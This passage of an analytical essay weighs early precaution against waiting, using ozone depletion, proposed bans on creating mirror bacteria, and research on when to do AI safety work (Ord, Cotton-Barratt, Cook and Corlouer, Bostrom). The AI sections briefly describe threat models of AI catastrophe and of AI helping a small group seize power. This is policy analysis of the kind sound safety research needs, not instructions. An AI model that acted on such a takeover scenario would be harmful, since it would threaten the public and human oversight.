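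It is also unclear whether ozone loss threatened human survival. The ozone loss that Newman and colleagues simulated would have severely harmed farming, health and wildlife, but people could have covered their skin, stayed indoors at noon and bred hardier crops. Extinction would have required a further disaster, such as the collapse of most food chains, and their simulation did not test for that.

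The Antarctic hole was also an almost ideal warning, because it was dramatic, appeared over a nearly uninhabited continent, and came while most of the world's ozone was still there. Without it, governments might well have stopped at the Vienna Convention for years, since the 1984 forecasts gave them little reason to hurry. The early work still helped, because there were already scientists who understood the chemistry and diplomats who had a treaty to build on.

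Getting such a warning was partly luck. Manufacturers had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, and Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine instead. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone. Crutzen thought these compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

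## Mirror bacteria: restraint before the technology exists

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, and no business depends on one, whereas factories were already making CFCs by the hundred thousand tonnes when Molina and Rowland published their warning. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

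Many molecules come in two forms that have the same atoms joined in the same order but are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things nearly always use only one form of each. They build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" parts. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all these molecules had the opposite handedness. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

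On its own, a mirror bacterium should work just as an ordinary one does, but its interactions with other living things could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and may not recognise the mirror shapes. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small wounds or the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would fail to clear mirror bacteria, and that many animals and plants would be as vulnerable as people. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies.

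Most food has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness. In *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, the journalist Tom Ireland (2026) reports that experts believe bodies and soils contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow.

The warning in *Science* says that lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, cannot be ruled out, though it does not predict human extinction. If such infections occurred, the later layers of defence would be weak. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only a few existing antibiotics would work and that protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible. People in a refuge might survive, but when they came out, the bacteria could still be in the soil and killing their crops. Nearly all the protection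 would therefore have to come from prevention.

### Why the scientists spoke in 2024

The warning had 38 authors working in nine countries, including China and the United States. Two had won Nobel Prizes and 16 belonged to national academies, according to Think Global Health. Some had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". She gave up her own work on it. Most of the authors say they were sceptical of the danger at first. They had more reason than most people to hope the danger was imaginary, though this doesn't prove them right.

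They asked governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to say that they would not pay for it. They also wanted limits on a few components that would bring a whole organism much closer. They did not want new restrictions on most mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. The ban would include bacteria engineered to survive only in a laboratory, because such safeguards might fail through evolution or human error, and somebody else could remove them once a weakened version existed.

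*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* estimated that making mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments, which left time to act first. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* gives a further reason not to wait: containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, leaving no warning time.

Rules also take years to put in place. Serious negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty came into force in 1997. If states had started negotiating a mirror-life treaty in 2025 and taken as long, it would have come into force in 2042. A common estimate in 2024 was that scientists could make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, or between 2034 and 2054. If every year in that range is equally likely, there is a 40 per cent chance that scientists would be able to make them before the treaty came into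 force. If states waited until 2035 to start, the chance would be 90 per cent.

These figures are rough. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years, which would halve both percentages. The figures would also hold only if somebody chose to make the bacteria as soon as it became possible. But the example shows why a threat decades away can still leave little time for a treaty. A funder can refuse an application much faster, so the scientists sensibly asked for that too.

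### Many statements, but no treaty

The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and in September Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in *Science*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation held in Tokyo by researchers who build synthetic cells.

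Some funders acted on their own. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation has done the same. Britain's main public funder did less, adding mirror biology to its list of research topics that could be misused.

In February 2026 WHO described the years before the technology exists as a window of opportunity. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and for a global forum to define red lines. The board advises the Secretary-General and cannot make rules itself. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, has convened an international group to propose rules, according to its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four leaders, Chenli Liu, runs a research institute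 in Shenzhen and signed the warning in *Science*. His role matters because RAND thinks prevention will not last unless the United States works openly with China. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that specialists met again in Singapore in September 2026.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, is disappointed that major scientific bodies have not imposed a moratorium. He told Ireland that a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life would be a simple place to begin. This seems right, because researchers would give up almost nothing by making the promise. Ireland reports that the people who issued the warning know of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria.

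Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, argue for acting before a dangerous technology exists. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, the United States had already used two bombs when the United Nations set up a commission to control atomic energy in January 1946. States have since tried to limit who owns such weapons, and nine countries now have them.

### What scientists still dispute

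In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says that pretty much everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. There is less agreement about the evidence. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence about the threat was lacking, and another thought that natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a mirror organism. The Academies did not take a position.

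The main uncertainty is how the immune system would respond. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably caused the body to make antibodies, which supports the warning. But some of the sugars that immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders vary in handedness between species, so a mirror cell might look less unfamiliar than the scientists fear. According to kz24.news, British government advisers have also suggested that reversed molecules could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. By the warning's reasoning, however, a mirror bacterium might not need any special means of infection if nothing in the body stopped it from multiplying.

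Scientists also disagree about how far limits should go. Mirror versions of some of a cell's more complex parts might be useful for making drugs, but they would also bring a mirror organism closer. Fady would prefer that nobody make them, though he could accept it if the makers were certain never to take the next step. Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*.

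At the workshop, the environmental scientist Romy Chakraborty said it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe hears the same view from many people and asks how they would know when it was no longer too early. She wants them to agree in advance which signs to watch for and who should watch for them. The asteroid agencies have done this with their 1 per cent thresholds. But astronomers can measure an asteroid's approach, whereas RAND expects few reliable early signs of mirror life. A laboratory might also keep its progress secret. Agreed milestones would still be useful for open research, but they cannot be the only trigger for a ban.

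### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsealed roads.

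Mirror bacteria fit the first half of the dilemma well. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found only limited federal spending on mirror life, mainly two 2019 grants totaling nearly $4 million. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* calls interest in the bacteria "currently academic". No company is in DuPont's position to lobby against a ban, and several of the people who would have lost their projects helped write the warning.

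But control could get harder even if nobody invests in mirror bacteria. Chemists will keep improving mirror molecules for medicine, and biologists will keep learning to build ordinary cells. The UN board expects such progress to make mirror life cheaper to create and to allow a wider range of people to attempt it. Collingridge worried mostly about widespread dependence on a technology, but the problem here would be the number of people able to create mirror life, since any one of them could defeat a ban.

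The harm may be knowable early on. In 1992, scientists writing in *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would have built-in protection against attack from normal life. WHO says that scientists discussed the danger informally for decades, but that nobody assessed it thoroughly until mirror life began to look possible to make. People lacked the knowledge partly because they had not looked for it, and that problem is easier to fix than Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

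The same history is a reason to be careful with arguments from theory. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, suggested mirror life might be safe to experiment with because it would not interact with other life. Church later signed the warning, which identifies much the same lack of interaction as the danger. The later argument is better because it takes into account that the body's defences could also fail to interact with the bacteria. Still, scientists could change their minds again.

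Waiting may not reveal what harm a mirror bacterium would do, whereas in Collingridge's dilemma people who wait at least learn what the harm is, even if it is then harder to control. According to the notes of the British meeting, we won't understand many of the risks "unless it comes into being". If making the organism is the only way to be certain about these risks, waiting for certainty means taking them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. A ban fits this advice and has option value, since governments can lift it, while nobody could remove an escaped bacterium from the world's soils.

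Researchers can also gather some evidence without creating mirror bacteria. They could test how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules, which Fady thinks should not be hard with a laboratory and funding. Adamala and colleagues also recommended such work, provided that it was open and international. A strong immune response would weaken the case for the ban, while the lack of one would weaken the sceptics' case.

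### The precedent of Asilomar

Biologists had tried early restraint before. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene that caused cancer. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures matched to the estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous experiments.

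The conference influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East. The institutes issued their rules in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within three years, as experience and new tests suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than people had feared. By the early 1980s, most of the work needed no special permission.

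The early limits on genetic engineering hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. After weeks of work there, the team found that it had copied the rat gene instead, because of contamination. But genetic engineering still became a large industry, so the delay did no lasting damage to the field, and it gave scientists time to find out whether the fears were justified.

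Asilomar is a good precedent for limiting research before anyone has been hurt, but a weaker one for expecting to relax the limits later. Scientists could make recombinant bacteria in a secure laboratory and see how they behaved, but a ban on making mirror bacteria would rule out that experiment. The restraint was also voluntary and applied only to those who took part. The meeting left biological weapons off its agenda, and in the same decade the Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A similar agreement on mirror life would need to include the governments that might be tempted to break it.

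### What early restraint could cost

How much research the ban would prevent depends on what it covers. A mirror bacterium might be used to make mirror drugs, but the Venter Institute says that existing chemical methods can meet the medical need. Suppose the bacterium would save drug companies $10 billion, while an escape would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage would exceed the savings if the chance of such an escape were more than 1 in 10,000. The dispute over the immune system is far from establishing that the chance is that low.

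Extending the ban to useful mirror molecules might forgo medicines worth $200 billion. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the wider ban would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least a further 1 in 500. Sunstein's objection that precautions carry their own risks is therefore weak against a ban on the organism, but serious against a ban on the whole field. Somebody who also counts the loss of all future generations would put the damage much higher than $100 trillion and might still favour the wider ban. But that reasoning could justify stopping a great deal of biology, including work that might protect people from the next pandemic.

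*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of a US biosecurity board, proposes questions to ask before any experiment that could do serious harm. One is whether the research addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. Making a mirror bacterium would be hard to defend on those grounds because its expected benefits are modest and chemists have other ways to achieve them.

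A public warning can also give people ideas. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria released a 299-page technical report, but the basic idea had been in print for more than thirty years, and laboratories had openly described a mirror cell as their goal. Funders could hardly have refused such projects without a reason. RAND also thinks secrecy would be unworkable and would make rival states more suspicious of each other. On balance, the scientists were right to publish the warning, though details of how to make the bacteria should be shared much more cautiously than the reasons not to make them.

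Focusing on a distant danger may also distract from present ones. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes a critic who says that focusing on something hypothetical lets scientists avoid the question of regulating gain-of-function research, which gives germs new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. This criticism has some force, because regulators and journalists have limited time. But it is a reason to address both dangers, especially since a ban on mirror bacteria would take little time while nobody is trying to make them.

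A ban on mirror bacteria might last for decades even if the fears prove mistaken. Officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA after researchers built up a safety record, but researchers cannot build one for mirror bacteria while the ban holds. Tests on mirror molecules could provide some reassurance, but perhaps never enough to satisfy a cautious regulator. An unnecessarily long ban seems acceptable for the bacteria themselves. Mistaken limits on mirror molecules and cell parts, however, could block useful drugs, so governments could set an expiry date for those limits and require regulators to justify them again before renewal.

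## AI safety research: what to do early and what to leave for later

Biologists can promise not to make mirror bacteria even if they know little about how to make them, but making advanced AI safe takes research, and researchers may not know what to study until the systems exist. AI safety research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people want and cause no serious harm, even if they become more capable than people. In 2014 and 2015, two Oxford researchers asked how much of this work to do early.

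The systems that worried AI safety researchers were hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work as well as a person, and a superintelligence would do nearly all of it far better.

### Ord's five factors

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, first considers nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, which favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find later that another risk was more urgent, that she studied the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she could have used that knowledge to choose better work.

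Four other effects favour starting early. One is course setting, which means checking whether an effort is heading the right way and redirecting it if not. Suppose a movement trains ten specialists a year in a risk that turns out to matter little. It will have trained 20 people for the wrong job if somebody notices after two years, and 120 if nobody notices for twelve.

Self-improvement is work that makes a person or an organisation more capable in the long term. A student who earns a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who earns it at 50. For Ord, self-improvement also includes gaining political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse.

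Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. A person could work for an hour and invest the wages, which at a real return of 3 per cent a year would buy two hours of work in about 23 years. Recruiting can increase labour much faster because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But a movement eventually runs out of people who are easy to interest, and if it grows too fast it may lose its values or fall apart.

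The last factor is serial depth, the number of stages that people must finish one after another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, however many of them there are. If a safety problem needs five successive discoveries, each depending on the one before and taking three years, it will take fifteen years to solve, and extra money in the last five will not help much. Ord was least certain of this factor, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. Yet it is the factor closest to lead time, and nobody can say when specialist research has to begin without some idea of it.

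Ord advised building general capacity first. Money, influence, skills and supporters can be used against whichever threat turns out to matter, so they lose little value if people can't yet foresee that threat clearly. He wanted more of this work over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both comparisons have the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of technical research.

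These figures are guesses that depended on AI being far away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years off.

Readers who replied in 2014 found it harder to separate research from growth. One pointed out that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Researchers also learn things by trying that they would never learn by planning. Ord had allowed for this by counting such early research as a means to growth or course setting. His position is consistent, but it makes his advice much less definite, because almost any good early research attracts people or shows where to go next.

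Another reader asked whether 25 to 35 years was a long time. If AI might arrive in either 10 years or 50, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, then someone who started now would do a much larger share of the relevant research in the 10-year case than in the 50-year case.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument precise. He compared two problems: making AI safe if AGI arrives soon (S), within 20 years, and making it safe if AGI arrives later (L), in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either problem is

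v = p × m

where p is the probability that people will face the problem and m is the chance that the extra work solves it.

To estimate m, he assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. If it might take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold step in this range is equally likely to contain the answer, then each tenfold increase in total effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 of a percentage point if people will do 100 anyway, but only 0.011 if they will do 1,000. The value of an extra year is therefore inversely proportional to the total.

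This gives

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here n measures how relevant today's work will be to the problem, so it accounts for nearsightedness, and r is the total relevant work people will do before they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because work is worth less on a problem that gets more of it.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, for estimates. By the medians, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. The result is

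0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. This was because only people already working on the problem could prepare for AI that came in 2025, while many more would be able to work on AI that came in 2060.

The model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which today's work attracts more. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent now also raises it by 1 per cent at every later date. What matters then is how much work people have already done, h:

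v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

His colleagues' median estimate was that late arrival had so far received 3 times as much work as early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so extra work on late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as extra work on early arrival.

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about future researchers. Suppose people have done 10 researcher-years of work on the late arrival of AGI and will have done 1,000 by the time it comes. In the first model, an extra year of work now raises the final total to 1,001. In the second, it raises the present total by 10 per cent, and that percentage increase persists, so the final total is 1,100. The extra year therefore adds 100 researcher-years, which is the kind of growth Ord hoped for from recruiting.

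Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. But the estimates varied so much that either model could support either conclusion:

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
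| Work done so far, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The second model's range is 0.17 to 17. All the estimates came from one institute, so the uncertainty may be even greater than these ranges show.

The result also depends on how fast returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2. The first model would then give almost exactly 1, so early arrival would have no advantage.

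He concluded only that neither kind of work was clearly better by a large factor and that early arrival perhaps deserved more attention than it was getting. He suggested that people hate to look silly and that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for something that will probably not happen in that time. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* similarly recommends dividing resources between threats that may arrive at different times. This seems right, because Ord's advice suits a threat known to be 30 years away, but if the threat might be 10 years away, some people should prepare for that now.

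### Would anyone sound the alarm?

Researchers would not have to guess when AGI will arrive if they could count on a clear signal that it was close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no such signal would come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced his essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and quoted its warning that people who wait for one will, at best, act when it is "too late to help much".

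Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. He inferred that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but it is embarrassing to be the only one who runs. He predicted that signs of AGI would be like the smoke, and that experts would always be able to argue about them.

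He added that even inventors often fail to foresee how soon a technology will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. He chose these examples because they are striking, and other inventors have been far too optimistic, as Musk was about Mars. The examples therefore don't establish that forecasts are usually too late, but they do show that an expert's forecast can be badly wrong, which is enough to make waiting risky.

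Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, expected ample warning of AGI from early signs he called canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that there may not be ample time between these signs and AGI. Even clear signs might not leave enough time, since the time needed depends on what people have to do. Two years might be plenty to test a system but far too little to negotiate a treaty.

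An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests agreeing in advance on a sign that one has begun, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This would work somewhat like the astronomers' 1 per cent threshold. People could still argue about how to measure half of a researcher's labour, but they would no longer have to argue about what to do once they had measured it. The sign would come too late, however, for measures that take a long time to put in place.

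### How fast to spend the money

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) of the Center on Long-Term Risk tried to turn such judgements into a budget. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing risks from AI. Each year she can spend it on research, spend it on influence over the companies that build AI, or save it and earn a return. Research and influence together make the world more prepared, and she aims to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, whenever it comes.

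A funder of AI safety research should not spend everything at once, because returns diminish and old work loses value. In Cook and Corlouer's main estimate, doubling a year's spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 23 per cent faster. They also guess that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. But if the funder waits too long, AGI may arrive before the money is spent.

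They found that the funder should usually spend 5 to 35 per cent of her capital a year, whereas actual funders were spending at most 3 per cent. If the problem is of medium difficulty, she should spend about 30 per cent a year if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12 per cent if it is 2040 and 10 per cent if it is 2050. Of the $4 billion in capital they assumed, 3 per cent is $120 million and 12 per cent is $480 million.

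Whether a harder problem calls for faster spending depends on how soon AGI will arrive. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so added preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, a funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is far off, she may do better to save until she can afford enough preparation to reach it.

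If an alarm gave the funder six months' notice of AGI and she could spend 10 per cent of her money in that time, the expected benefit would be 36 per cent higher than without an alarm. If she had a year's notice and could spend 20 per cent, it would be 56 per cent higher. To the authors' surprise, the prospect of an alarm also increased how much she should spend beforehand, so it was not a reason to wait.

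The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The authors think its biggest weakness is that it handles research by other people poorly. If universities and companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's timing hardly matters. The authors also assumed that her spending could not delay AGI.

Cook and Corlouer's model used an estimate of $32.3 billion for the wealth of the wider movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. Within weeks, in November 2022, his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The model did not include the sudden loss of a donor. Recruits and published research would have survived the collapse better than his money did, so some of the general resources in Ord's list are safer to accumulate than others.

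### What to leave for better tools

If AI will soon do research better than people can, much of today's research may be wasted effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and they agree that people should leave some problems until then. For example, if AI will soon make it much faster to find new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today helps mainly during the years before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably come late in the period of rapid progress, though they want a few people to learn about it.

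Other problems will arise before the tools that could solve them. AI might help a small group seize a country before anyone has a superintelligence to advise on preventing it. The group would then control the superintelligence once it was built, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Making AI safe is also hard to leave to a superintelligence, because people would first need to know they could trust it.

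Some problems also need to be solved early even though they arrive late. Governments are now setting rules on autonomous weapons that may shape how many drones they build later. They will probably make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need years to learn enough to make good decisions. AI might speed up the drafting without helping people negotiate or learn any faster.

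Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win a race to superintelligence. If the United States and China both fear losing, each might promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

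Their test is more useful than a general preference for early or late work because it looks at each problem separately. But anyone applying it must count only on tools that people are likely to have and be able to trust. An official who expects a superintelligence to solve everything will see little to do now, and if it arrives late or gives bad advice, he will have lost years he could have spent preparing.

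### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work may be harmful no matter when people do it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Refusing would be kinder, because with the chalk she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones.

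Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure at some point. (They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

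It follows that people should not provide the safety measures.

An optimist would deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while power can do damage even when used carelessly. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a single bad period could lead to failure.

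This makes perfect safety unlikely but does not make failure certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI will certainly fail and kill a million people. With the measure, it might never fail, but a failure would kill ten million. The measure then saves lives on average only if it has a more than 90 per cent chance of preventing failure. The argument is therefore strongest when a later failure would be vastly worse, such as one that killed everyone.

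Even then, it counts only the first failure. The climber who breaks a few bones may recover and climb again, and without chalk she will later fall from a greater height. A small accident is worth having only if it stops people from building more powerful AI or teaches them to do it safely. Otherwise, it just adds to the deaths. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn enough from one accident, and they call it somewhat naive to hope that a severe one would end all climbing.

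The argument does give researchers a reason to choose carefully among safety projects. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which may bring dangerous systems sooner. Making AI more reliable at everyday work might have this effect, but a better test for dangerous behaviour probably would not. Recruiting carries a similar risk, because people who become interested in powerful AI may decide to build it, and Ord's hundred later hours would be worth much less if many of them were spent that way.

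### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures. If people delay building it to make it safer, some of those it might have cured will die in the meantime.

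He counts only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence went well and people aged no further, they might live another 1,400. If it goes wrong, everyone dies. Launching it at once, with a probability P of catastrophe, lengthens the average life if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

so even a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable if the only alternative were never to launch. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

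Bostrom also calculates, however, how long people can wait. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.02 × 1,400, or 28 years of life per person. But each person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing an 80 per cent chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 28 years. These roughly cancel, and in his full calculation the best delay is about eight months, or 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

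Bostrom also thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and perhaps use it to help them. This is an extreme case of nearsightedness, since much of the best work can't be done until the threat is in the laboratory. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then consider a short pause before using it widely. Under many of his assumptions, the pause should last months or a few years.

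A badly run pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one. If only some countries stopped, the work could move to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. Companies might also keep improving their computers during the pause, and AI could then advance explosively once the pause ended.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and these conclusions depend heavily on that choice. By his 2013 estimate of the future's value, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point, even though about 62 million people die in a year. Two people who agree on every technical question could still disagree by decades about when to launch if only one of them counts people who do not exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people now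 alive might also doubt the 1,400 years of life, since no medicine has come close to providing that.

Bostrom's argument against long delays in launching AI does not count against starting safety research early. Research that reduces the risk beforehand doesn't keep anyone waiting for a cure, and in his tables a lower starting risk usually makes a long pause unnecessary.

### How the 2014 advice looks in 2026

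In January 2026, Toby Tremlett reposted Ord's essay on the EA Forum and asked whether the movement should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade, at the expense of research. One commenter, Mjreard, thought so, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Ulf Graf thought more growth might have been worthwhile and pointed to a Dutch-led movement that persuades people to choose more meaningful careers. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer depended largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. A few comments from people already in a movement are weak evidence about how fast it should have grown.

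The technical history supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that even in 2019 the best language models were barely coherent. Someone who wanted to study the safety of such models in 2014 would have had almost nothing to test. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

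Ord's estimate of the time available now looks too long. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. He may be wrong, and he has a commercial interest in people believing that his product is powerful. But if he is right, Ord's schedule, which would have moved the emphasis to specialist research around 2024, would leave about four years for that research. That is not much if the problem has several stages.

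The movement also had less time to grow. At 20 per cent a year, a movement grows about ninefold in twelve years and takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold. An hour spent recruiting in 2014 might therefore still have been worthwhile by 2026, but it probably did not bring in a hundred hours. Cotton-Barratt's advice to prepare for early arrival has held up better because it did not depend on knowing the date.

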